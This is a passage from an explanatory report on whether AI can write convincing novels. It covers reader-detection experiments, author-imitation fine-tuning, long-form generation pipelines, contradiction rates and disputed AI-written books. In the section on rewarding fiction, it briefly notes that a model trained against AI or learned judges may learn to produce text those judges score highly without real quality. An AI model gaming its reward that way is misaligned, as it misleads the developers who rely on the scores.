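The 52% is what random guessing would produce, but the 39.4% is not. If 424 people all tossed coins, the share of correct answers would typically land within a few points of 50%:

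standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 424) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

A result of 39.4% is more than four standard errors below what random guessing would produce. Most of these readers probably noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Participants who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. Weisberg's explanation, in TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*, is that the AI stories were clearer and usually stated their message outright, while the human stories left more for the reader to work out. A reader who finds the AI story easier to enjoy and assumes that a human wrote the better story will guess wrong.

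The study's main weakness is that it used only six stories. With more than 2,000 readers, it measured reactions to those six texts precisely, but three other stories from the same journals might have beaten ChatGPT. The model is also several generations old, so the results may understate what current systems can do at this length.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, four by ChatGPT and four by Lawrence and three other established authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported that his readers couldn't reliably tell the human and AI stories apart and preferred the AI ones. After a round two years earlier, Lawrence concluded that the human authors still had the edge, according to Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown*. The two rounds are only weak evidence that AI fiction improved, because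 the participants chose to take part and the stories changed between rounds.

### Trained writers against models imitating famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with stronger writers and used more demanding judges. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which award the highest degree in creative writing. The writers and three AI models both had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood.

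For each author, the writers and models received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. That account came from a real passage by the author, which neither the writers nor the models saw. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

The AI models wrote under two conditions. In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote their excerpts from these instructions without further training. In the fine-tuning condition, the team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's own words. Each copy could then write a new passage in its author's style from a description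 it hadn't seen before.

Readers compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written excerpt or, with the author's original passage alongside, the one closer to the author's style. Three of the MFA writers and about 20 general readers with college degrees, out of 516 in all, judged each pair. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

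### What fine-tuning changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that readers preferred the AI excerpts to the human ones. The percentages for fine-tuning come from the paper, and those for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompting | AI chosen, prompting | Odds ratio, fine-tuning | AI chosen, fine-tuning |
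|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA writers: better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

It is easy to misread an odds ratio of 8.16 as meaning that experts chose the AI excerpt eight times as often as the human one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The ratio here divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Since readers had to choose one or the other, a probability p of choosing the AI excerpt gives:

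odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

With p = 0.74, this is (0.74 / 0.26)² ≈ 8.1. The experts therefore chose the AI excerpt for style in about three out of four comparisons, nearly three times as often as the human one. The AI still won clearly, but by a much smaller margin than the odds ratio suggests.

Before fine-tuning, experts preferred the human excerpt nearly three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred the AI one. One reason for the disagreement is that prompted models used many clichés, which experts disliked and general readers didn't seem to mind. Fine-tuning removed much of the difference in clichés between human and AI prose.

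After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI, but the experts preferred it only slightly on quality. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI 52% to 63% of the time. This estimate comes from 270 expert judgements of only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. The result is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can match trained writers at this task, and weaker evidence that it can beat them.

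The two conditions also used different sets of authors and models. To account for the different authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared results author by author, combining the votes of all readers. The AI's share of wins on quality rose by a median of 13.4 percentage points after fine-tuning, with increases for 24 of the 30 authors. Most of those votes came from general readers, who outnumbered experts seven to one on each pair.

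General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 on quality in the comparisons using fine-tuned models, while the experts scored 0.67. The general readers' 70% is a valid average, but it does little to predict which excerpt a particular reader will like.

The MFA writers were at a disadvantage because they had to imitate a famous author's voice on an assigned subject. They had 20 excerpts to learn from, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. Novelists normally choose their own voice and story, so beating these writers at imitation is different from beating them at their own fiction. Readers also didn't compare the quality of the AI's writing with that of the famous authors.

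The task also required very little plotting, because the description specified what happened. A novelist has to decide what happens over hundreds of pages.

### Who can spot AI writing

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments in which readers also struggled to identify AI writing, including poems and self-descriptions. In Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry study, readers identified the source of a poem correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In six experiments on short self-descriptions, with 4,600 participants, accuracy was 50–52%. Training people to recognise text from GPT-3, an early language model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

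Averages like these can hide a skilled minority. If one reader in ten always answered correctly and the other nine were right 47% of the time, overall accuracy would be 52%, which looks like guessing. Some evidence suggests that such readers exist. People who use language models for writing every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to specific features of the text. Sears and Weisberg found that people who reported more expertise with AI were better at detection, but people who reported more expertise with fiction were not.

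An AI-written novel could fool almost everyone who reads it but not those who use chatbots all day, and one of those readers can post a convincing list of giveaways online. Whether the novel counts as convincing then depends on which readers the test includes. The same novel may also become easier to recognise as more people become familiar with AI prose, although models are changing too.

A small study of translation shows how closely readers' guesses about which text is human can depend on which one they prefer. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations of literary excerpts. They labelled single excerpts correctly in 34 of 60 cases, which is consistent with chance. After seeing both versions, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one.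 All 11 readers who preferred the machine translation made this mistake.

If readers of fiction think the same way, a detection test partly measures whether people like the text. Readers would then often judge an AI novel they enjoyed to be human, and might judge a dull human novel to be AI. Researchers therefore need to compare AI novels with human novels of similar quality, and should report how often readers mistake the human ones for AI.

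The largest comparison by number of readers was a New York Times quiz, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI passages. With so many participants, random variation among readers can't explain the eight-point lead. The choice of passages could, because different excerpts might have reversed such a small margin.

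### How an "AI" label changes ratings

Several experiments have tested whether readers judge a story differently when they think a machine wrote it. In Sears and Weisberg's first experiment, readers rated stories higher when told the author was human. They gave the highest ratings to AI-written stories that they believed were by a human.

Earlier studies found much the same. University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* describes a May 2023 survey of 260 American adults by Rachel Son and colleagues, which used a 1,000-word ChatGPT story and a version the researchers had edited to add metaphors and imagery. Readers were equally engaged by both versions but enjoyed the story more when they thought a person had written it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better* reports that the author label affected enjoyment more than the content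 did, which isn't very surprising, since both versions told the same story.

The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes another study, co-written by Haoran Chu, in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones. Telling readers that a story came from AI lowered its ratings, even when a person had written it.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of an author label is to vary only the label on the same text. Todasco and Cesare (2026) did this in *Know Your Author* with two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, with an author line naming "J. Taylor" or Claude, or with no author line. The analysis included 254 people, after excluding 46 who couldn't recall the label or answer a simple question about the story.

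| Author line | Average rating (1–7) | Typical estimate of writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in rating weren't statistically significant, and the stories with no author line scored lowest, so Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for the AI label. But the study was too small to rule one out. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the human label's advantage between about −0.2 and +0.6 points (95% interval), and an advantage of half a point would matter to a publisher.

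The label had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story had taken to write. Readers who gave higher estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, but enjoying it may have led them to assume it took longer, rather than the other way around. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while those with a high opinion were not. A small average effect can therefore hide a strong reaction from some readers.

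The size of the penalty probably varies with the story, the audience and the wording of the label. Todasco and Cesare called Claude "an AI system specialized in creative writing", which sounds more impressive than a plain statement that ChatGPT wrote the text. The penalty is irrelevant for a convincing novel, because readers don't know that AI wrote it. It would affect an openly AI-written book's chances of becoming a bestseller, and it could also affect a secretly AI-written book if readers become suspicious halfway through.

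### From short passages to whole books

No published experiment appears to have had readers finish an entire AI-written novel without knowing its origin, though a small study may have escaped notice. None of the fiction experiments above used even a chapter of a novel, and the longest texts took about five minutes to read. The Indian Express, reporting on Sears and Weisberg's work, still treated it as an open question whether AI can sustain quality and character development over a full novel.

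Readers of short passages have a fair chance to notice clichés, stiff dialogue or an overexplained message, but many of the faults that would spoil a novel can't appear. A 450-word excerpt is 0.5% of a 90,000-word novel. It leaves little room for a character to forget her brother's death, and none for a mystery to go unsolved or the same argument to recur in six chapters. Readers also can't judge a novel's pacing, its character development or whether its ending follows from what came before.

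Small faults also accumulate. Suppose that each 450-word stretch of an AI novel has a 1% chance of containing something that convinces the reader a machine wrote it. The novel has 200 such stretches, and if the chances are independent:

chance that the reader notices = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An experiment with single excerpts would almost certainly miss a 1% effect, so readers could score at chance on every excerpt and still recognise most of the books. The assumption of independence overstates how well readers would do, because someone who misses one of the model's habits on page 10 may also miss it on page 200. But some habits only become noticeable through repetition, such as ending paragraphs by stating the moral, which becomes tiresome after fifty pages.

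Evidence suggests that AI stories have recognisable patterns beyond their wording. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by people and by five language models, written from the same 10,272 prompts, and used software to describe each story's narrative choices. The models' stories resembled one another and contained fewer unusual choices than the human stories. A classifier could still separate the two groups very accurately after the researchers had edited the stories for style. Readers may not notice these patterns in a single story, but a novel contains far more narrative choices, and someone who reads several AI novels would be more likely to notice what they share.

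Chakrabarty and colleagues give the best argument for taking short passages seriously. Novels are made of passages, and people write them piece by piece, so a system must be able to write a good passage before it can write a good novel. They add that a person could steer a model through a book one excerpt at a time. They estimate that 100,000 words of raw AI text in an author's style cost a median of $81 to generate, compared with $25,000 for one of their MFA writers, though the $81 excludes the work of steering and editing.

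A convincing novel needs good prose, which the experiments suggest AI can often write, but good prose isn't enough. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't yet balance coherence, plot and theme over thousands of words without help, although they thought it was only a matter of time. A person steering the model in the way they describe would supply much of what the excerpts don't test, so the resulting book would count as AI-assisted writing, not autonomous generation.

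Some features of these experiments make detection look easier than it would be in ordinary reading. Participants know that AI may have written the text, and in Sears and Weisberg's test they knew that exactly one of the two stories was written by AI. A whole novel gives readers much more evidence, but they may be less inclined to use it. Someone who buys a thriller at an airport usually isn't looking for signs of AI, and may blame a careless editor if a character's eye colour changes in chapter 12.

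Sales provide some indirect evidence of how readers judge complete books. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. This might be because readers like them less, but people who use AI to produce books quickly may also spend less on covers and advertising, or have fewer existing fans.

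A direct experiment would be affordable. A 90,000-word novel takes a little over six hours to read at 240 words a minute. At the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers, each reading would cost about $94. Ten readings each of ten AI novels and ten comparable human novels would cost under $19,000. The researchers would have to use the first novel that each system produced, without choosing the best draft, and ask readers about the author only after they had finished or given up. The number who gave up would also be a useful result.

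## How a program writes a whole novel, and where it fails

Programs that write novels differ mainly in how they plan the book and how much of the earlier text they give the model when it writes the next chapter.

### One long answer, or an outline and chapters

The simplest method is to ask for the whole book at once, but models often miss the requested length. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked two models for 10,000-word stories in a single call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the requested length on 21% of its first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most of the older models it tested fell short when asked for much more than 10,000 tokens.

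Developers can train a model to write longer texts. LongWriter-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, averaged about 13,400 words in one test, but that is only a seventh of the length of a novel. Wan and Chen point out that good training texts become very scarce as length increases.

Most systems therefore plan first and write in parts. In two early examples, Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023), a language model expanded a premise into an increasingly detailed outline and then wrote the story from it. An outline sets the direction of the story, but it can't include details that the model invents while writing. If the model gives the heroine a scar on her left hand in chapter 3, the scar won't be in the outline when the model reaches chapter 20.

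Writing in parts is common even for much shorter texts. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) needed stories of only 6,500 to 9,400 words but still prompted for one chapter at a time. It dropped several models whose stories broke off, repeated themselves or switched language.

Later systems add a memory. The kind that needs the least computation is a summary that the model rewrites after each chapter. DOME stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of people, things and the relations between them, but it needed about 3,500 calls to the model for one 10,000-word story.

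Some systems also divide the work among several agents. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, in which each character has an agent that proposes the character's next action, and a critic refines the proposals. An AI editor marked significantly fewer problems in Magnet's 20- and 100-page stories than in those by a single model or two earlier systems. Removing the critic made the results significantly worse.

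### Keeping a record of the story

Wan and Chen's own system, NSTAgent, starts with a premise of about 300 words and expands it into a chapter outline, which then stays fixed. A 100,000-word book has about 40 chapters. Before each one, the model receives the outline and a structured record with three parts: every character's current situation, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and unresolved plot threads, such as an unexplained clue. The model can also search and reread earlier chapters. It writes the new chapter, tries again if the length misses the target by more than 20%, and updates the record.

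The table compares this system with others on the same kind of prompt. In each pair, the first figure is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the second for GPT-5.6 Luna. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, listed the contradictions and rated the writing from 1 to 10. For the longest stories, it mainly checked the last 10,000 words or so for contradictions, comparing them with everything that came before. Costs are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

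| Method | Length in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality | Cost per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 10,000 | 9.3 / 8.0 | 8.7 / 9.2 | $0.02 |
| Knowledge graph (DOME) | 10,000 | 16.8 / 11.4 | 4.9 / 7.0 | $0.76 |
| Event plan and compressed history (StoryWriter) | 10,000 | 11.8 / 7.7 | 7.4 / 8.4 | $0.07 |
| Outline and rolling summary | 10,000 | 9.2 / 6.7 | 8.9 / 9.2 | $0.19 |
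| Outline and tracked record (NSTAgent) | 10,000 | 6.4 / 6.8 | 9.0 / 9.3 | $0.17 |
| Outline and rolling summary | 100,000 | 11.8 / 9.4 | 9.0 / 9.1 | $1.39 |
| Outline and tracked record (NSTAgent) | 100,000 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 9.2 / 9.2 | $1.32 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the tracked record made no real difference at 10,000 words but a clear one at 100,000. Summaries fail because the model repeatedly rewrites them, and facts change in the process. In one story, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later puts her birth at "approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 she gives a date in February 1963.

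A structured record keeps such facts fixed, but it also preserves mistakes. In another story, NSTAgent changed Bishop Armitage's name to Haldane in chapter 4, entered the new name in the record and used it from then on. The model could have corrected the earlier chapter, but it used its correction tool at most two or three times per story on average.

This is autonomous generation at the length of a novel, for less than $2, but no human readers evaluated the stories.

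### Three detective novels for about $20 each

An experiment from early 2026 used a simpler loop, and its author described the repairs in some detail. According to *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026), the author chose a genre, the humorous "buddy cop" mystery, and xAI's Grok wrote character sheets, notes on the setting, a style guide and an outline. An automation tool called n8n then repeated the same steps for every chapter:

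1. Find the next chapter in the outline.
2. Fetch the last 2,000 words of the book.
3. Expand the outline entry into a detailed brief for the scene.
4. Draft the chapter.
5. Criticise the draft and plan improvements.
6. Rewrite the chapter and add it to the manuscript.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the books for about $20 each. The author thought the criticism step noticeably improved the prose over a single draft, but reports no test of this. The style is a poor guide to what the model can do, because the author deliberately asked for typical AI phrasing and left the list of forbidden words empty.

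The author describes intervening several times, although the post claims that the genre was the only human decision. Instructions borrowed from a friend's project had confused the point of view in the early chapters, so the author had an AI rewrite those chapters. The author also had Claude list all continuity errors and plot holes in each finished manuscript and regenerate the affected chapters. Claude then flagged the second book's outline as too similar to the first book's, so the author used Claude instead of Grok to outline the third.

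These novels don't count as fully autonomous, because a person noticed problems, decided which checks to run and changed the method between books. But AI did most of the rewriting, so a developer could probably build the same checks into the loop.

The system's short memory is a more serious weakness. The last 2,000 words may not cover a full chapter, so a detail invented in chapter 3 is lost by chapter 5 unless the outline or character sheets include it. The final check can't reliably catch every error. When Wan and Chen had a model list the contradictions in complete stories, it found an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories five times as long. They think the model couldn't list every contradiction in the longer stories.

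### Why a large context window isn't enough

A 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens, which many current models can take in at once, but a model may still fail to use an earlier sentence when it becomes relevant. For example, it may write that a character has never been to Paris, even though one line 200 pages earlier mentions her honeymoon there. Nothing marks that line as important, and the new sentence fits the paragraph before it.

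Reading tests show how hard it can be for a model to keep track of a whole novel. *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (2026), by Katherine Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, cites several. In one, models judged claims about novels correctly 59.8% of the time when a single sentence could settle the matter, but only 41.6% when they had to combine evidence from across the book. In another, none of seven models remained reliable beyond 64,000 tokens, or about half a novel.

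Some newer models are much better at finding plain contradictions. Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in stories, with the conflicting statements up to about 101,000 words apart, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported every one. A weaker model found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. However, the planted statements were conspicuous, and the model was told to look for contradictions. A model writing a novel has to notice a possible problem before it will check. GPT-5.6 Luna could search the earlier chapters as it wrote but almost never did.

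### The odds of a book without contradictions

Suppose a novel has 30 chapters, and each has a 2% chance of containing a contradiction that nobody repairs:

chance of a clean book = 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

This assumes that every chapter carries the same risk and that an error in one chapter doesn't make errors in others more likely. In practice, later chapters have more facts to contradict, which lowers the odds of a clean book. Errors may also cluster in certain books, leaving more of the others clean. For a 90% chance of a clean book, the risk per chapter would have to fall to about 0.35%.

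Measured rates suggest that 2% is optimistic for the models of 2025. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had a range of models write stories from 2,000 prompts, with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to find contradictions. The best model, GPT-5, had 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520. If those rates held for a 90,000-word novel and errors occurred independently, the expected number per book would be:

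GPT-5: 0.113 × 9 ≈ 1.0, so about 36% of books would be clean

Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.520 × 9 ≈ 4.7, so about 1% of books would be clean

*ConWriter* (2026) warns that a low error rate can also be misleading if a model writes much less than requested, because an unfinished story has fewer details to contradict. This doesn't explain GPT-5's result, since its stories averaged 9,050 words. Across the models, most errors involved factual details or the timeline. Contradictions typically appeared around the middle of a story and involved facts from its first third.

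Wan and Chen's rates are far higher. At 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, a 90,000-word novel would have about 65. Much of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. On the closest comparable measure, DOME scored 1.0 in Li and colleagues' test and between 6.9 and 9.6 in Wan and Chen's, although the tests also used different models and prompts. Wan and Chen's judge model counted each planted contradiction under about four categories on average. It also reported a contradiction of the expected type in a quarter of the control passages, which contained none. Even if the true number were a quarter of 65, the novel would still have about 16 contradictions.

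A reader may not notice most of these errors. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and two professional web novelists found 17.1% of them, while the automatic checker found 55%. The novelists probably caught fewer than a careful reader would, because they earned $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days. If the stories were 8,000 words long and the novelists divided them equally, each had to read 400,000 words a day, which takes about 28 hours at an ordinary reading speed, so either they skimmed or the stories were much shorter.

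Contradictions alone don't rule out a convincing novel. Human authors make continuity mistakes too, so two or three needn't reveal that a program wrote the book. Sixteen would be harder to excuse, especially in a detective story, where readers look closely at dates and alibis.

The most recent model in these tests is GPT-5.6 Luna, so they don't show how well the flagship models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, perform over the length of a novel. Those models may well make fewer mistakes, and an error rate from 2025 is a poor basis for forecasting 2030.

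### The same plots again and again

A model can avoid contradictions and still write much the same story every time. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery.

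To measure such repetition, the team cut stories into short segments. For each segment, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story, and GPT-4 checked how many contained a similar plot development. If p is the share that did:

originality = −ln(p)

A development that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.7, and one that appears in only 1 of 20 scores 3.0. The full score averages these values, giving more weight to continuations that start earlier, because a development the model repeats with little context is especially predictable. The scores agreed moderately well with people's ratings of how surprising each segment was.

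Human-written stories scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. The two models also repeated each other's plot developments, so switching models wouldn't have helped much. Choosing the most original of 100 alternatives at every step brought one story closer to the human level, but took 2,000 times as many calls to the model.

Models newer than GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories of 200 to 300 words with stories written from the same prompts by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People read a story by one model and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the choice was between a story by a different model and one by a human, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their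 word choices more random, did little to help.

*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the most popular models trained in China. Their plots developed in much the same way, often with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

A program's novels can resemble each other and still be convincing, because readers judge each one by itself. The resemblance matters more for a publisher who wants several books, as the two similar detective outlines show. It also limits how much a developer gains by generating 100 novels and keeping the best, because the drafts will contain far fewer than 100 different ideas.

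### Flat characters, rushed endings and repeated phrases

Counting contradictions doesn't measure whether a character changes. It may even favour characters who don't, since someone who stays timid throughout never acts inconsistently. The closest measurement Elkins cites is a study of emotional arcs by Tian and colleagues, who found that AI stories were uniformly positive and had less tension than human ones. A character who never faces serious trouble has little reason to change. When the researchers explicitly built features such as turning points into generation, performance improved by more than 40%, which suggests that better planning can fix part of the problem.

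The evidence on pacing mostly shows that AI stories rush. Xu and colleagues measured how often originality fell sharply right after a surprising development. On one set of prompts, the rate was 11.3% for GPT-4's stories and 3.7% for human ones. The AI stories tended to introduce something intriguing and then resolve it abruptly or drop it.

These stories were only about 500 words long, and novels may instead be padded. NSTAgent rejects a chapter that is more than 20% shorter than planned, so a model with too little plot has to fill the space. Wan and Chen's quality ratings don't measure pacing separately, so they don't show how often this happens.

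The contradiction counts don't measure repeated phrasing. None of the 19 types of error that Li and colleagues look for covers it, and Wan and Chen acknowledge that their error rate doesn't include it either. A novel could end every chapter with the same image and still get a perfect consistency score. The detective novels' author admits that their prose repeats itself, but had asked for typical AI style, so the novels are weak evidence of how common the fault is.

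### Elkins's paradox

Elkins asks why models write long fiction so badly when their developers value books so much. Meta trained models on pirated books although internal documents called one plan a "medium-high legal risk", and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies. She answers that fiction requires three things that current systems handle poorly.

The first is what she calls narrative causation. A good plot development surprises readers when it happens and seems inevitable afterwards. Elizabeth and Darcy look mismatched at the start of *Pride and Prejudice*, but by the end their marriage seems natural. A model that writes from beginning to end commits to each sentence before it has worked out what the ending will need.

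Later events in fiction also change the importance of earlier details. When a dull dinner guest turns out to be the murderer, for example, the reader has to reinterpret everything he said. Most other writing repeats or emphasises what matters, so a model trained mainly on it gets little practice at hiding an important fact in plain sight.

Elkins's third demand is that word choice, sentence rhythm and individual scenes build towards the same feeling over hundreds of pages. Current models keep neighbouring sentences consistent, but she thinks they don't plan far enough ahead to prepare a climax in this way.

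The paradox is weaker than it sounds. Elkins concedes that about two-thirds of the titles in one large training collection were non-fiction, and that nobody outside the companies knows which kind of book helped most. Learning to predict the next word of a novel also gives a model plenty of practice at continuing sentences, but none at finishing its own book and finding out whether the ending works, so we shouldn't expect this training alone to produce a good novelist.

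Her argument about plot applies mainly to systems that write the whole book in one pass. A system with an outline can settle who the murderer is before it writes chapter 1, and NSTAgent's list of unkept promises is a simple way to make sure that clues are followed up. Elkins also cites Anthropic research that found small-scale planning. A model writing a rhyming couplet came up with possible rhyme words before it began the second line.

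NSTAgent never changes its outline, and it can edit earlier chapters only to correct errors. If the model generates a better ending in chapter 35, it can't go back and plant a clue in chapter 4, as a human novelist would in a second draft. This supports Elkins's account of what is missing, but a developer could add a second draft.

The reading tests Elkins relies on are weaker support, because they measure understanding, not writing. She doesn't expect the limits to be permanent. Her laboratory is studying complete AI-generated novels, and its early findings suggest that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompts and workflow. Her argument describes well what current systems do badly, but it gives little reason to think they will still do it badly in 2030.

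Researchers could test narrative causation by stopping readers shortly before the end of a novel, asking them to predict what will happen, and asking afterwards whether the ending made sense. If AI novels have the weakness Elkins describes, readers should find their endings easier to predict or less convincing than those of comparable human novels.

### Why good fiction is hard to reward

Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check success, such as a won game or a formal proof. The developer can then run millions of attempts and reward the successful ones without human judgment. For a novel, only a reader can make the final judgment, and reading each book takes hours.

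Wan and Chen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to write chapters. The model made 256 attempts at each of 48 training steps, or 12,288 in all. If each attempt had been a complete novel, and one person had read each novel for the $94 estimated earlier, the readings alone would have cost about $1.2 million. A single score for a whole book also wouldn't identify which of its 90,000 words to change.

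They avoided both problems by rewarding single chapters and using AI judges. A chapter of the wrong length earned nothing. Otherwise, with every score between 0 and 1:

reward = ½ × (consistency + quality) / 2 + ½ × accuracy of the updated record

A chapter that scored 0.8 for consistency, 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for its record would earn a reward of 0.8. Quality makes up a quarter of the reward, and no part depends on the book's ending. After training, contradictions fell by about a fifth and the quality rating rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. These results come from one training run and 20 test stories, and DeepSeek models judged both the training and the test. The small model may partly have learned to produce text that DeepSeek models score highly.

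A more basic limitation of AI judges is that they can score a competent but forgettable book almost as high as a masterpiece. In Wan and Chen's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna's stories scored 9.2 for quality when it wrote them in one call and 9.3 with the full planning system. NSTAgent's 100,000-word books also averaged 9.2. The judge was rating how well each story fulfilled its prompt rather than its literary merit. With scores already this high, a model trained on them would gain almost nothing by writing better.

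Human preferences are closer to what a novelist needs, but it matters whose preferences are used. Training a model to please general readers would do little to remove the clichés that such readers tolerated in the experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Trained writers are more consistent judges, but they are scarce and expensive. Developers can train a second model to predict these writers' judgements and use it as a cheaper substitute. The writing model may then learn to produce text that the second model scores highly but that would annoy a real reader.

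Elkins hypothesizes that preference training may also make stories more alike by discouraging conflict and anything that might offend. Thennal D K and Hatzel have slight evidence for this. Of all the models they tested, the one whose stories were least alike was an early version of a small model, from before its preference training.

Consistency is much easier to reward than literary quality, because a judge can point to two sentences that conflict. Developers can therefore expect steadier progress towards coherent, and probably convincing, novels than towards novels that would impress a literary jury.

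## Published books written, or allegedly written, with AI

Several novels written largely by AI, or alleged to be, have reached editors, prize juries and paying readers since 2025. Unlike the participants in controlled experiments, these readers could judge a whole book, and some had money or a reputation at stake. But the public rarely learns how such a book was written. In three of the four best-known cases, the author denies the main accusation, so those books are evidence about AI only if the accusations are true.

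### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl*, which rose to the top of Amazon's horror chart in spring 2025. Dorn (2026) reports in *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI* that Wildfire, a British imprint of the publisher Hachette, then bought the book directly from Ballard, without an agent, and released it that November. Another Hachette imprint, Orbit, was preparing the American edition when accusations of AI use spread, and Hachette withdrew the book in March 2026 (Dorn, 2026).

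The accusation is that AI generated most of the text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that Hachette acted after an independent analysis concluded this. Ballard denies using AI herself. According to The Week's *When bots write books*, she says an acquaintance who edited the book used it. Even by her account, AI affected the text, but it isn't clear how much of the prose it produced.

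*Shy Girl* is better evidence that such a book can sell than that it can convince readers. The book was already a success when Wildfire bought it, so the editors had a reason to want it whatever they thought of the prose. Some readers were also suspicious early. In May 2025, six months before the British edition, one wrote on Reddit that the book might be entirely AI-written.

### A $2 million auction

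Jerry Falade, a Nigerian-born graduate student, had no sales record when he sent the crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* to the agent Marc Gerald. Solym (2026) reports in *Scandale et soupçons d'IA* that 14 American publishers competed for it and that Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, offered more than $2 million. It is unclear whether anyone had signed a final contract.

Partway through the submissions, an editor pointed out possible signs of AI. Gerald's agency questioned Falade, found his answers credible and didn't run a detector. The agency says that parts of his account changed at a meeting on 29 July 2026, and it then withdrew the manuscript. Substack's *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use* quotes the agents' email telling publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". The agents meant that they lacked proof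 of how Falade wrote the book, not that AI wrote it.

Falade denies that AI wrote or revised the novel. He says he used AI only for research, according to The Week, and he has posted messages about the book from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He argues that racial bias lay behind the suspicion. Solym found no public evidence that would settle that question, and noted on 1 August that nobody had released the disputed passages or the draft history. Neither Solym nor Substack gives a figure for how much of the text a model might have written.

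The case shows how hard it is for professionals to tell by reading whether a person or an AI wrote a novel. Either an editor mistook Falade's own prose for AI writing, or a model wrote much of the book and most of the bidders missed or ignored the signs. Gerald still calls the manuscript brilliant.

### The Goncourt longlist

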